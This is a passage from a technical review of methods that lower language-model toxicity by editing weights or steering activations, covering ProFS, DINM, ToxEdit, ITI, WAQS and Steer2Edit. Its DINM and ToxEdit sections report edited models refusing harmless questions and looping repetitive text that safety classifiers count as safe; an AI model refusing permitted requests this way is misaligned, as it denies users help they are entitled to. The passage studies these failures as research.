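| All 24 layers | 49.80% | 46.25 |
| 5 pairs | 40.68% | 31.19 |
| 50 pairs | 30.64% | 31.37 |
| 1,000 pairs | 26.62% | 32.26 |

Skipping the centring gave by far the lowest toxicity but ruined the model, so toxicity scores alone are not enough to choose between edits. Given the word "Bloody", the edited model wrote "Sunday" followed by a repeated fragment that looks like computer code. The common direction $\mu$ is almost identical to the first singular vector of the uncentred matrix, so without centring the edit removes $\mu$ first.

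The choice of layers matters almost as much. Editing layers 1 to 10 raised toxicity to 75%, and editing all 24 cancelled the benefit and damaged the text. Uppaal and colleagues explain this by earlier findings that lower layers process shallow features and upper layers process meaning. That may explain why the upper layers are the right place to edit, but not why editing the lower layers makes the model more toxic. Editing layers 10 to 20 hardly raises perplexity, so it looks like a reasonable compromise for someone who cares more about fluency. The paper's main text gives layer 11 as the starting point for GPT-2, but its appendix attributes the 26.83% result to layers 15 to 24, a discrepancy that matters to anyone repeating the experiment.

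Fifty pairs produce most of the effect, and increasing the number from 500 to 1,000 adds almost nothing. Results from very small samples are unreliable. With five pairs, the standard deviation over three runs was about four percentage points, and ten pairs did slightly worse than five.

ProFS also tolerates wrong labels. When Uppaal and colleagues swapped the toxic and non-toxic texts in half the pairs, toxicity rose only from 26.83% to 28.15%. Swapping a pair flips the sign of its row $t_i$ in the difference matrix, but this doesn't change the product $t_i t_i^\top$, and the singular directions depend only on the sum of these products. This tolerance is useful when annotators disagree about which text is worse.

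ProFS removes whatever most strongly distinguishes the toxic texts from the Wikipedia passages paired with them, whether or not that difference is toxic. For example, the second direction in layer 14 promotes "really" and "kinda" as well as "damn" and "stupid", probably because the toxic texts were more informal. The edit may therefore suppress some harmless casual language, and measuring perplexity on Wikipedia would not reveal this.

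### One set of directions for all layers

ProFS computes separate directions for each layer, and in some layers they may not capture toxicity well. Duan and colleagues repeated the calculation on Qwen3-0.6B and found that the top directions of several middle layers promoted swear words. In layer 27, near the end of the model, the top direction promoted "Conference", "Broadcasting" and "Historic". Projecting out a direction like that would somewhat impair the model and do little to reduce toxicity.

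Their alternative, GLOSS, pools candidate directions from all layers. It scores each direction by the share of its top tokens that appear on a list of bad words, keeps those that score well above average, and uses principal component analysis to combine them into a small set. It then projects this set out of the down-projection matrix in every layer it edits. A direction found in a middle layer can be used in other layers because all layers read from and write to the same residual stream. When Duan and colleagues added such a direction to average activations from the first and last layers, the tokens those activations promoted changed from neutral words to swear words.

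The comparison also tests ProFS on newer and larger models. Each cell gives the Detoxify score on RealToxicityPrompts, then perplexity.

| Model | No edit | ProFS | GLOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.452 / 10.6 | 0.317 / 12.5 | 0.253 / 11.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.427 / 9.7 | 0.296 / 11.6 | 0.245 / 11.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.424 / 15.8 | 0.231 / 18.8 | 0.228 / 17.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.469 / 9.7 | 0.227 / 10.8 | 0.214 / 10.1 |

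ProFS reduced toxicity by between 30% and 52%, so it also works on models other than GPT-2. GLOSS was clearly better on the two 8B models. On the other two, it reduced toxicity only negligibly more than ProFS but damaged the text less. A separate fluency score shows the damage more clearly than perplexity does. On Llama 3.1 8B, this score fell from 5.44 to 4.24 with ProFS and to 5.17 with GLOSS.

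The test probably overstates GLOSS's effect slightly, because GLOSS selects directions with a list of bad words and Detoxify is sensitive to the same vocabulary. As a control, Duan and colleagues projected out the same number of random directions. Qwen3-8B's toxicity stayed at 0.462 while its perplexity rose to 13.8, so moderate damage alone did not make the model less toxic.

### Editing the gate matrices

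*Model Surgery* (2024) changes the multipliers instead of the columns. Many recent models have a third matrix in each MLP block, the gate projection, whose output scales the intermediate numbers before the down-projection. The method trains a linear probe to detect an unwanted behaviour, then shifts selected rows of the gate matrices using the probe's direction, to move the hidden output away from the region associated with that behaviour. The experiments cover toxic text, using prompts from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, as well as the model's attitude and its resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training).

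### DINM: tuning one layer on one example

ProFS calculates its edit directly from a formula. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring), which instead trains a small part of the model very briefly. Knowledge editing was developed to correct single facts in a model, and DINM applies it to harmful answers. DINM mainly teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Only some of the nine categories in the paper's benchmark, SafeEdit, concern toxic wording, such as offensiveness. The others include crime, privacy and physical harm.

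DINM needs one harmful request $X$, with a safe and an unsafe answer. It runs both answers through the model and picks the layer where their activations differ most:

$$\ell_{\text{toxic}} = \arg\max_{\ell}\; \lVert h_\ell^{\text{safe}} - h_\ell^{\text{unsafe}} \rVert_2 .$$

It then tunes only the down-projection matrix of that layer, usually for ten steps, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -0.1\,\log p_{\text{new}}(Y_{\text{safe}}\mid X, S) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid q, S)\,\Vert\,p_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid q, S)\big).$$

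The first term makes the safe answer more likely. The second penalises changes in how the model responds to an ordinary question $q$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. DINM appends $S$, a short instruction to answer reasonable requests, to every user's message, including after the edit.

Wang and colleagues then tested the edited models on variations of the original request that removed the attack wording or used other attacks and questions. The share of safe answers rose from 43.5% to 86.7% for Llama 2 7B Chat and from 47.3% to 96.8% for Mistral 7B. Editing on an offensive request also made the models safer in the other eight categories.

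The appended instruction contributed a good deal to this. The next table averages over the original request and its variations.

| Safe answers | Original | Instruction only | Edit only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 44% | 65% | 82% | 89% |
| Mistral 7B | 46% | 72% | 80% | 97% |

When the edit and the instruction are each used alone, much of the edit's advantage comes from requests close to the one it was tuned on. When both the question and the attack were new, the edit alone produced 52% safe answers from Llama 2 and the instruction alone 55%. For Mistral, the figures were 61% and 75%. Someone who downloads the edited weights without the instruction would therefore get a noticeably weaker defence than they would expect from the headline figures.

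Searching for the best layer to edit improved the results. When Wang and colleagues edited a randomly chosen layer instead, the averages with the instruction fell from 89% to 80% for Llama 2 and from 97% to 68% for Mistral. The search always picked the last layer in Mistral, and layer 29 of 32 for most requests in Llama 2. For these two models, always editing a layer near the end might have worked nearly as well as the search.

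Wang and colleagues suggest that DINM partly erases toxicity from the weights, whereas ordinary fine-tuning only diverts activations away from it. Their evidence is modest. Measured with a linear probe, the edited matrix became 2.72% less toxic. The activations flowing into it did not change, which is expected because DINM doesn't alter anything before that matrix.

The edited models also became worse at ordinary tasks. When asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, they usually apologised and declined to give an opinion. Mistral's accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 51.2% to 47.5%. Many of the safe answers were repetitive. When asked how to intimidate someone with foul language, the edited Mistral apologised and repeated that it was "illegal and unethical to assist with that" until the output ended.

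### Repetition that passes for safety

A safety classifier would accept an answer that made no sense. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* investigated how often this happens. The study took 50 requests from SafeEdit and edited six models of 7 to 8 billion weights with DINM and with FT-M, a more conventional fine-tuning edit. Besides a safety classifier, it used a repetition detector that flags an output if one token dominates it, the same phrases make up most of it, or it ends in a loop. The detector is designed to flag only severe repetition, so it probably misses milder cases.

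With a learning rate of $5\times10^{-4}$ and ten steps, DINM eliminated nearly all unsafe answers, but most of the models started to repeat themselves. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Ministral 8B produced almost nothing but repetition. For example, one answer to a request for help hacking a cash machine was the word "Car" over and over. Only Qwen2-7B gave safe answers without noticeable repetition, and it did not do so when the study edited it with FT-M.

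Some of Mistral's collapse comes from the learning rate, which was fifty times higher than the $10^{-5}$ Wang and colleagues had used for that model. They had used the higher rate for Llama 2, and nobody had recommended it for Mistral. However, Wang and colleagues' Mistral outputs were repetitive even at the lower rate.

The study also tried five learning rates from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-3}$ and between 1 and 15 steps. Larger rates and more steps generally produced fewer unsafe answers but more repetition. At small rates, unsafe answers declined slowly and levelled off above zero. For most models, no setting removed the unsafe answers without damaging the text.

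The study therefore counts both unsafe and repetitive outputs as failures, and chooses the learning rate and number of steps that minimise the total. For Mistral, the best setting by this measure was two steps at $5\times10^{-5}$, far gentler than the setting that had produced almost perfect safety scores. For Qwen2-7B, the high learning rate was still best, with 13 steps. In a later test on 100 English requests, human annotators judged 88 of Qwen2-7B's answers unsafe before editing and 3 afterwards, so DINM can work properly on a suitable model.

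With settings tuned in this way, several models did worse on the later requests than they had during tuning. Edits made in English mostly failed to protect against the same requests in other languages, again with Qwen2-7B under DINM as the main exception. Applying several edits one after another caused further problems in most models.

Counting failures in this way would also improve tests of toxic text, where the same confusion arises. It would have caught the uncentred version of ProFS if the output was repetitive enough. But it misses excessive refusal, because a model that politely declined every request, even harmless ones, would have no failures.

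### ToxEdit: an edit that the input switches on

In *Adaptive Detoxification*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured excessive refusal by comparing a model's answers to harmless instructions before and after editing. After editing with DINM, Llama 3 8B Instruct answered 99.4% of the variations on harmful requests safely, but it apologised and refused when a user asked what to cook for a sick girlfriend. Its answers to harmless instructions scored only 3.9 out of 100 for similarity to the original ones, and their fluency score fell from 7.89 to 1.20.

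Their method, ToxEdit, keeps the original down-projection matrix of one layer and adds an edited copy, tuned on a harmful request and a safe answer much as in DINM. A small classifier reads the activation at the last token of the prompt and decides which matrix the model uses:

$$W_{\text{used}} = \begin{cases} W_{\text{original}} & \text{if the classifier judges the input harmless,}\\ W_{\text{edited}} & \text{if it judges the input harmful.}\end{cases}$$

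Lu and colleagues trained the classifier on 4,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts. It worked best between layers 10 and 15, where it made almost no mistakes. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

| Edit | Safe answers to harmful requests | Similarity on harmless instructions | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINM | 99.4% | 3.9 | 1.20 |
| ToxEdit, always on | 99.3% | 6.7 | 2.47 |
| ToxEdit with classifier | 98.6% | 95.4 | 8.07 |

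The always-on version shows that the edited matrix is as destructive as DINM's. The classifier only prevents the matrix from being applied to harmless requests, so the classifier's training data matters. When Lu and colleagues trained the classifier on prompts from other sources, the similarity score fell from 95 to about 65, although the model remained just as safe.

Weight edits are attractive partly because the edited model loads and runs like the original. ToxEdit loses this advantage because it needs an extra matrix, a classifier and switching code. It might also do much less against toxic text, because its classifier looks for harmful requests and, like gated steering, could miss innocent-looking half-sentences.

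## Folding a steering direction into the weights

ProFS removes toxic directions from weight matrices, while projection steering removes them from activations. Under certain conditions, the two operations give exactly the same output, so a developer can try out a direction by steering, which is easy to adjust, and then store the best version in the weights. If those conditions don't hold, the edited model is not equivalent to the steered one, and the steered model's test results don't apply to it.

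### Projecting a matrix instead of its output

Let $d$ be a steering vector of length one, and let $W$ be a matrix that writes to the residual stream, such as the down-projection of an MLP block. The matrix receives a vector $z$ and produces $h = Wz$. Projection steering replaces $h$ with $h' = h - d(d^\top h)$. Substituting $Wz$ for $h$ gives

$$h' = Wz - d(d^\top W z) = (W - dd^\top W)\,z.$$

The matrix $W' = W - dd^\top W$ doesn't depend on the activations, so a developer can compute it once and store it in place of $W$. ProFS makes the same rank-one edit for each toxic direction.

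Here is an example in two dimensions:

$$d = \begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad W = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad z = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The original output is $h = (2, 1)$. Its component along $d$ is $0.6\times2 + 0.8\times1 = 2$, so steering subtracts $2d = (1.2, 1.6)$ and leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$. For the weight edit, $d^\top W = (2, 3)$, and therefore

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}1.2&1.8\\1.6&2.4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.8&-0.8\\-0.6&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

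Multiplying this by $z$ also gives $(0.8, -0.6)$. Both methods give the same result for every other $z$ too. For example, both give $(-0.8, 0.6)$ for $z = (0, 1)$.

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) also uses a partial version, $W' = W - a\,dd^\top W$. Setting $a = 1$ removes the component along $d$, while values between 0 and 1 only weaken it. Changing the minus sign to a plus strengthens the component, but it does so by multiplying the existing component, so it cannot make a block write a direction it never wrote.

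### When the whole model behaves identically

The derivation above covers a single matrix, but projection steering usually acts on the whole residual stream. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) prove that projecting the stream at every layer and every token has the same effect as editing every matrix that writes to it. These matrices are the token embedding, the position embedding if the model has one, all the attention output matrices and all the MLP down-projections. Any output bias $b$ needs the same edit, $b' = b - d(d^\top b)$.

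The proof follows the stream through the model one addition at a time. Let $x$ be the stream just before a block adds $Wz$. In the steered model, an earlier projection has already removed the component of $x$ along $d$, so $d^\top x = 0$. Projecting the sum gives

$$(x + Wz) - dd^\top(x + Wz) = x + (W - dd^\top W)z = x + W'z,$$

which is what the edited model computes. Both models start from the same projected embedding, so the first block receives the same input in both and adds the same output, and the same is then true of every later block. This is pure algebra, so it applies to a toxic direction as much as to any other.

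Some models, including GPT-2, use one matrix for both the embedding and the unembedding. In these models, editing the embedding also changes the final token scores. The effect is probably small, because the stream has no component along $d$ by that point. However, the last normalisation rescales each coordinate separately and can bring some of the component back. Storing the two matrices separately and editing only the embedding avoids the problem.

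Editing only some of the matrices has a weaker effect than projecting the stream. Suppose earlier layers have written a component of 5 along $d$ and the current block adds 2. Projecting the stream leaves 0, but editing only this block's matrix removes the 2 and leaves the 5. ProFS changes only the down-projections in the upper layers, so its results can't be taken as results for projection steering at every layer. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) notes that a change to a block's output can depend only on that output, while a change made after the output is added to the stream can depend on the whole stream.

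Projecting the stream at a single layer cannot, in general, be folded into the weights. A skip connection carries the stream past each block unchanged, and as Zhu and Khalili (2026) point out in *WAQS*, this path has no weight matrix to edit. Editing the earlier layers would also remove the direction from layers that the steering had left alone. Editing the later matrices that read the stream would not be exact either, because they receive a normalised copy, and the normalisation divides by the size of the whole vector, including the part that the projection should have removed.

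Partial suppression can also differ between the two methods, because steering at several layers shrinks the same component repeatedly. Suppose the embedding contributes 8 along $d$ and nothing else writes to that direction. If steering halves the stream's component after each of the next three layers, it falls to 4, then 2, then 1. Edited matrices halve each contribution only once, which leaves 4. Full projection avoids this difference because removing a component twice is the same as removing it once.

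### Blocks that normalise their output

In Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models, each block normalises its output before adding it to the residual stream. The normalisation divides the output vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each coordinate by a stored scale. Editing the matrix that precedes this step is therefore no longer equivalent to projecting the normalised output.

The problem occurs in the example above even if every scale is 1. The original output $(2, 1)$ becomes $(1.26, 0.63)$ after normalisation, and projecting this gives $(0.51, -0.38)$. The edited matrix produces $(0.8, -0.6)$, which becomes $(1.13, -0.85)$ after normalisation. This vector has the right direction but is more than twice as long as it should be, because normalisation restores the length that the edit removed.

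If the scales differ between coordinates, the output's direction is wrong too, because a vector perpendicular to $d$ may no longer be perpendicular to it after scaling. The edit $W' = S^{-1}(I - dd^\top)S\,W$, where $S$ is the diagonal matrix of scales, corrects the direction. The error in length remains and varies from token to token, so no fixed edit to $W$ makes the two models identical.

An edit can be useful even if it isn't equivalent to steering. ProFS and GLOSS both worked well on Gemma 2 9B, which normalises its block outputs in this way. A developer of such a model just has to test the edited version itself.

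### Additive steering and bias terms

Additive steering adds the same vector $c$ whatever the input. If it does so at every token, a developer can fold it by adding $c$ to the output bias of the block just before:

$$(x + Wz + b) + c = x + Wz + (b + c).$$

Unlike projection, folding a steering direction into the weights works at a single layer, because it doesn't need to change the contents of the skip connection. Lee and colleagues subtracted a swearing column in the last layer of GPT-2. Because GPT-2 has output biases, the same edit could be made permanent by changing the output bias of the last MLP block.

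Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, folded their own method, ITI, in this way. ITI steers selected attention heads to make a model more truthful. For head $i$, let $z_i$ be its output, $\theta_i$ the direction from the average for false answers to the average for true ones, and $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation of the activations along that direction. Let $Q_i$ be the part of the attention output matrix that handles the head. With strength $\alpha$, the stream after the attention block is

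$$x + \sum_i Q_i\big(z_i + \alpha\sigma_i\theta_i\big) = x + \sum_i Q_i z_i + \alpha\sum_i \sigma_i Q_i\theta_i .$$

The last sum contains no activations. ITI therefore adds one constant vector per layer, however many heads it steers, and this vector can serve as the attention block's output bias:

$$b_{\text{layer}} = \alpha\sum_i \sigma_i Q_i\theta_i .$$

Li, Patel and colleagues published a stand-alone Llama 2 7B chat model with ITI folded in. Another published version, *honest_llama_7B* on Hugging Face, uses a strength of 15 on 48 attention heads. Llama models have no bias terms, so these versions have to add them.

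The table compares ITI with supervised fine-tuning, which trained all of the model's weights on the same small set of questions. The first column multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative answers, so a model cannot score well by always replying "I have no comment." Loss is the logarithm of perplexity on a sample of web text. KL divergence measures how much each method changes the model's next-token probabilities.

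| LLaMA 7B | Truthful × informative | Truthful | Loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 30.5% | 31.6% | 2.16 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 36.1% | 47.1% | 2.10 | 0.01 |
| ITI | 43.5% | 49.1% | 2.48 | 0.40 |

ITI and fine-tuning made the model about equally truthful, but ITI kept its answers more informative. ITI also changed the model much more. It raised the loss from 2.16 to 2.48, which corresponds to a rise in perplexity from about 8.7 to 11.9. The comparison somewhat favors fine-tuning, because Li, Patel and colleagues mixed in further training on the web corpus they used to measure the loss, but ITI's loss was still well above the unmodified model's. Putting example questions and answers in the prompt scored 49.5% on the first measure, higher than either method, without changing any weights.

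These figures measure truthfulness in an early Llama model. They are good evidence that folding an offset is practical, but we can infer little from them about how much a folded offset would reduce toxic text.

### Which models can store a constant offset

A constant non-zero offset $c$ can be stored in a bias, which doesn't depend on the input $z$, but not in a weight matrix. An edited matrix $W'$ would need to satisfy $W'z = Wz + c$ for every $z$, and setting $z = 0$ gives $c = 0$. Glass and colleagues' statement that a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights" is therefore true of matrices but not of biases, which resolves its apparent conflict with the published ITI models.

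*Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (2026) treats a bias as one more row of the matrix, with an input that always equals 1. An ordinary matrix has no guaranteed constant input. Glass and colleagues' statement is correct for the Llama, Qwen and SOLAR models they edited as they stand, because those models have no output biases. A developer can add a bias, but this slightly changes the architecture, and the software that runs the model has to support it.

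The embedding table is an exception. Each token selects exactly one row, so adding $c$ to every row adds $c$ to the stream at every token. But this adds the offset before the first layer, whereas steering usually works best in later layers.

A matrix can also imitate an offset approximately. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, wanted Gemma 3 to follow an instruction without having it in the prompt. They ran the model with and without the instruction and averaged the differences in its activations, which gave them an offset. Gemma 3 has no MLP output bias and normalises the MLP's output, so they could not store the offset exactly. Instead, they turned it into a target output $t_i$ for each recorded MLP activation $z_i$, allowing for the normalisation scales, and looked for the matrix change $M$ that came closest to producing those targets:

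$$\min_M \sum_i \lVert Mz_i - t_i\rVert^2 + \rho\lVert M\rVert^2 .$$

The second term discourages large changes. Mazzawi and colleagues build on *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025), which also gives a way to adjust the normalisation scale, but they found that changing the matrix was enough.

A fit like this is only reliable on activations similar to the recorded ones. When Mazzawi and colleagues used their method to store a made-up dictionary of 32 entries, the model retrieved 91% of them with the original question wording and 43% with different wording. They also tested detoxification on a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion weights, using ten examples. The patched model rewrote toxic sentences politely without being instructed to. Its rewrites had a toxicity of 6.2%, compared with 6.7% for the original model with the instruction, but were less faithful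 to the reference versions (a similarity score of 62 against 68). The usual toxicity tests ask a model to continue a sentence rather than rewrite it, so these results are only weak evidence of how the method would perform on them.

Even where a bias is available, it applies to every token, including those in the user's message and any system instructions, while steering code can act on only selected tokens. This may affect ITI, because Li, Patel and colleagues describe applying the shift to the last token and repeating this for each new one. If they tested it that way, the stand-alone model also shifts prompt tokens that the steered model did not. A developer who intends to fold an offset into the weights should therefore steer at every token during testing.

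### Affine edits

An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant, $h' = Mh + c$. Projection has $c = 0$, while additive steering has $M = I$. Any affine map of a linear layer's output folds exactly if the layer has a bias:

$$M(Wz + b) + c = (MW)z + (Mb + c).$$

The new matrix is $MW$ and the new bias is $Mb + c$. *MidSteer* (2026) folds several kinds of steering into the attention output matrix this way, which adds no computation when the model runs. These include the reflection $I - 2dd^\top$, which reverses the component along $d$ instead of removing it.

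An affine map can also move a component to a normal value instead of zero. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, take that value from a reference point. Let $r^+$ and $r^-$ be the average activations with and without a behaviour, let $r = r^+ - r^-$, and let $d$ be $r$ scaled to length one. Their method replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h - dd^\top h + dd^\top r^- + \alpha r .$$

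The first two terms are ordinary projection. The third term sets the component to its average value in examples without the behaviour when $\alpha = 0$, and in examples with the behaviour when $\alpha = 1$.

Marshall and colleagues tested the affine version of projection on refusal in ten models. In one of them, a recurrent model, plain projection produced strings of numbers and word fragments, while the affine version produced coherent text. The reference point can therefore determine whether a model's output is coherent, at least for that behaviour and architecture. Folding the affine version into a layer without a bias would lose the constant that carries the reference point, leaving plain projection.

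They applied the map to the whole stream after a single layer, so that no information could bypass it through the skip connections. This form therefore can't be folded into the weights, but a version that acts at every layer can. To fold that version, the developer projects $d$ out of every matrix and bias that writes to the stream, then adds $s\,d$ to every row of the embedding table, where $s$ is the target value. No later block can change the component along $d$, so it stays at $s$ throughout the model. However, all layers have to share one target, although the normal value probably differs between them.

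The matrix part of an affine map lets the shift vary with the input. In *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples* (2026), the best constant offset for an attention block is the average difference between the desired and actual outputs, the same calculation that produces a mean-difference steering vector. An affine patch fitted to the same data took the current attention output as its input, and its constant part pointed in a broadly similar direction to that offset (cosine similarity 0.64). The experiments used 12 text-classification tasks, none of which measured the toxicity of generated text.

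### What gated steering loses

A gate $g(h)$ makes the steering strength depend on the input. The steered activation, $h - g(h)\,\alpha v$, is not an affine function of $h$, so no fixed matrix and bias can reproduce it.

To fold the steering into the weights anyway, a developer has to replace the gate with a constant. Suppose the strength is 10, one token in twenty looks toxic, and the gate averages 0.9 on those tokens and 0.05 on the rest. Fixing the gate at 1 would shift harmless tokens by 10 instead of 0.5, which would damage ordinary text. Fixing it at its overall average, about 0.09, would shift toxic-looking tokens by only 0.9 instead of 9, which would barely steer the model.

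*Representation Surgery* (2024) found a similar loss when reducing toxicity. Its method uses an affine map to give toxic activations the same mean and covariance as non-toxic ones, and normally applies the map only to activations from the toxic class. Applying it to all activations reduced toxicity more than any other method in the comparison, but raised perplexity on WikiText-2 from 22.6 to 54.0. Only this second version could be folded into the weights, because it applies the same affine map to every input.

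More flexible steering can also reduce toxicity further than a single affine map. Linear-AcT learns one affine map per layer from toxic to neutral activations. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) instead represents the activations with several centres, and reports toxicity up to 43% lower than with Linear-AcT, with no extra loss of general ability. If the shift depends on which centre an activation is close to, it is not affine, so it can't be folded into the weights without losing the extra reduction in toxicity.

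Toxification Reversal is even further from being foldable, since its vector changes with every token.

### WAQS: steering that depends on the input and still folds

Zhu and Khalili looked for steering that adapts to the input but remains affine. Their method, WAQS, trains a classifier whose score is a quadratic function of the activation:

$$f(h) = h^\top A h + c^\top h + b_0 ,$$

where $A$ is a symmetric matrix. Steering moves the activation in the direction that raises the score fastest, which is the gradient $2Ah + c$. With strength $\alpha$,

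$$h' = h + \alpha(2Ah + c) = (I + 2\alpha A)h + \alpha c .$$

The score is quadratic, so its gradient is affine. A linear classifier has $A = 0$, so its gradient is the constant $c$ and the method becomes additive steering. Setting the component along $d$ to a target value $s$ is also a special case. It uses the score $-\tfrac12(d^\top h - s)^2$, which is highest when the component equals $s$, and one step with $\alpha = 1$ moves the component exactly to $s$.

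Zhu and Khalili also prove that no other smooth score can be folded into the weights. If $h + \alpha\nabla f(h)$ is affine, then $\nabla f$ is affine, so the second derivatives of $f$ are constant and $f$ is at most quadratic. Steering along the gradient of a more complicated classifier therefore always needs extra computation when the model runs.

If the steering acts on the output of a linear layer, the new weights are $(I + 2\alpha A)W$ and the new bias is $(I + 2\alpha A)b + \alpha c$. If it acts on the layer's input, they are $W(I + 2\alpha A)$ and $b + \alpha Wc$. If $A$ is diagonal, the factor $I + 2\alpha A$ can also be folded into a normalisation layer's scales. In each case, the constant term needs a bias, so a model without biases needs a small change to its architecture.

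A full matrix $A$ would have almost 17 million entries for activations of 4,096 numbers. WAQS therefore builds it from a few pairs of vectors, and the main experiments use one pair. The table shows their results for Llama 2 7B on TruthfulQA, the question set ITI also used. "Frozen" steering uses the quadratic classifier but replaces its varying direction with the average one.

| Steering method | Truthful × informative | Truthful | Loss |
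|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 13.3% | 38.1% | 2.13 |
| Mean difference | 18.8% | 39.5% | 2.17 |
| Quadratic, frozen | 13.5% | 38.6% | not reported |
| Quadratic | 20.4% | 41.6% | 2.41 |

The frozen version did no better than the linear classifier, so the gain came from adapting the direction to the input. WAQS had a much smaller advantage over mean-difference steering, at less than two points. Its loss was higher, but the two methods had nearly the same KL divergence, so the two measures of damage gave different results. The advantage was larger on Gemma 3 12B, where WAQS scored 20.7% against 16.4% and had a slightly lower loss. Zhu and Khalili also tested refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but not toxicity.

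### Steer2Edit: spreading the change over heads and neurons

Folding is meant to preserve the effect of steering, whereas *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses steering vectors to decide which parts of the model to edit and by how much. For each attention or MLP block, it computes a vector $v$, the average difference between the block's outputs when the model shows the wanted behaviour and when it does not. For detoxification, $v$ would point away from toxic text.

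The method then edits components separately. A component is either one attention head's part of the output matrix or one MLP neuron's column of the down-projection. Each component has a matrix $W$ that turns an input $h$ into an output $Wh$, and receives a rank-one edit

$$\Delta W = \lambda\,u k^\top .$$

The edit changes the output by $\lambda u(k^\top h)$. So $u$ sets the direction of the change, $k$ determines which inputs cause it, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

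**Output direction.** Sun and colleagues require the edit to change the output only along $v$, so any vector $q$ perpendicular to $v$ must satisfy $\lambda(q^\top u)(k^\top h) = 0$ for every input $h$. Some inputs have $k^\top h \neq 0$, so $q^\top u$ must be zero for every such $q$. Only multiples of $v$ satisfy this, so $u = \hat v$, which is $v$ scaled to length one.

**Input direction.** The component's existing contribution along $v$ is $v^\top Wh = (W^\top v)^\top h$, which varies with the input. The edit should be large on the same inputs as this contribution, so the method chooses $k$ to make the correlation between the two as strong as possible. The edit's own contribution is proportional to $k^\top h$. If $k$ points along $W^\top v$, the two are proportional and the correlation has its maximum size of 1. The method therefore uses

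$$\hat k = \frac{W^\top v}{\lVert W^\top v\rVert}.$$

**Strength.** Let $\mu$ be the component's average input. The cosine $g = \cos(v, W\mu)$ is positive if the component usually pushes towards the wanted behaviour and negative if it usually pushes against it. The method chooses strengths for all the components together by maximising

$$\sum_i g_i\lambda_i - \rho\sum_i\Big(\eta|\lambda_i| + \frac{1-\eta}{2}\lambda_i^2\Big).$$

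The first sum rewards strengthening helpful components and weakening harmful ones. The second penalises large edits, and its absolute-value term sets many small ones to exactly zero. The constants $\rho$ and $\eta$ control the overall penalty and the balance between its two terms. Each component can be solved separately. For a positive $\lambda_i$, setting the derivative to zero gives $g_i - \rho\eta - \rho(1-\eta)\lambda_i = 0$, and the negative case is the mirror image. The solution is

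$$\lambda_i = \operatorname{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{\max(|g_i| - \rho\eta,\,0)}{\rho(1-\eta)} .$$

With $\rho = 1$ and $\eta = 0.2$, for example, components with cosines of 0.5, 0.1 and −0.4 get strengths of 0.375, 0 and −0.25.

The resulting edit is closely related to projection. Putting the three parts together gives

$$\Delta W = \frac{\lambda}{\lVert W^\top\hat v\rVert}\,\hat v\hat v^\top W,$$

which has the same form as the partial edit that Glass and colleagues use, with a separate strength for each component. For the two-dimensional matrix in the earlier example, full projection corresponds to $\lambda = -3.61$. A strength of −0.25 would remove only about 7% of the component along the steering vector.

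Steer2Edit changes only weight matrices, so it needs no bias or extra code, and the size of each edit's effect still varies with the input. But it leaves many components unchanged and strengthens others, so the edited model is not equivalent to one steered with the same vectors. Sun and colleagues report that it balances behaviour and general ability better than ordinary steering does. Their results cover safety, truthfulness and shorter reasoning, so a developer would have to test it on toxic text.

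## Which approach lowers toxicity with less damage to the text

If a developer folds a steering operation exactly into the weights, the edited model writes the same text as the steered one, so their toxicity and perplexity are identical. The damage can differ only if the two methods also use different directions, layers or amounts of change. Published comparisons nearly always vary several of these at once, so they are good evidence about the particular methods tested but weak evidence about whether weight edits or activation steering does less damage in general.

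### What a fair comparison requires

A fair comparison uses the same model and test prompts for both methods, and computes their directions from the same toxic and non-toxic examples. Changing the examples altered DESTEIN's toxicity score by more than the gap between competing methods in many papers.

The developer then runs each method at several strengths, varying the multiplier for additive steering, and the number of directions, the layers or the fraction removed for a projection edit. The developer measures toxicity and text quality at each setting and compares the methods' quality at equal toxicity. Suppose steering gives 30% toxicity at a perplexity of 21 and 20% toxicity at a perplexity of 25, while an edit gives 25% toxicity at a perplexity of 22. Interpolating between the two steering results gives a perplexity of about 23 at 25% toxicity, so the edit does slightly less damage at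 that level. If the developer had tried only the stronger steering setting, steering would have had lower toxicity but higher perplexity than the edit, and the developer couldn't have told which method was better.

Researchers should choose settings on different prompts from those they use for the final scores, because the best of many settings will look good partly by luck. In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) split their test items in half and chose settings on one half only. They also rejected any setting that raised perplexity on WikiText-2 by 15% or more.

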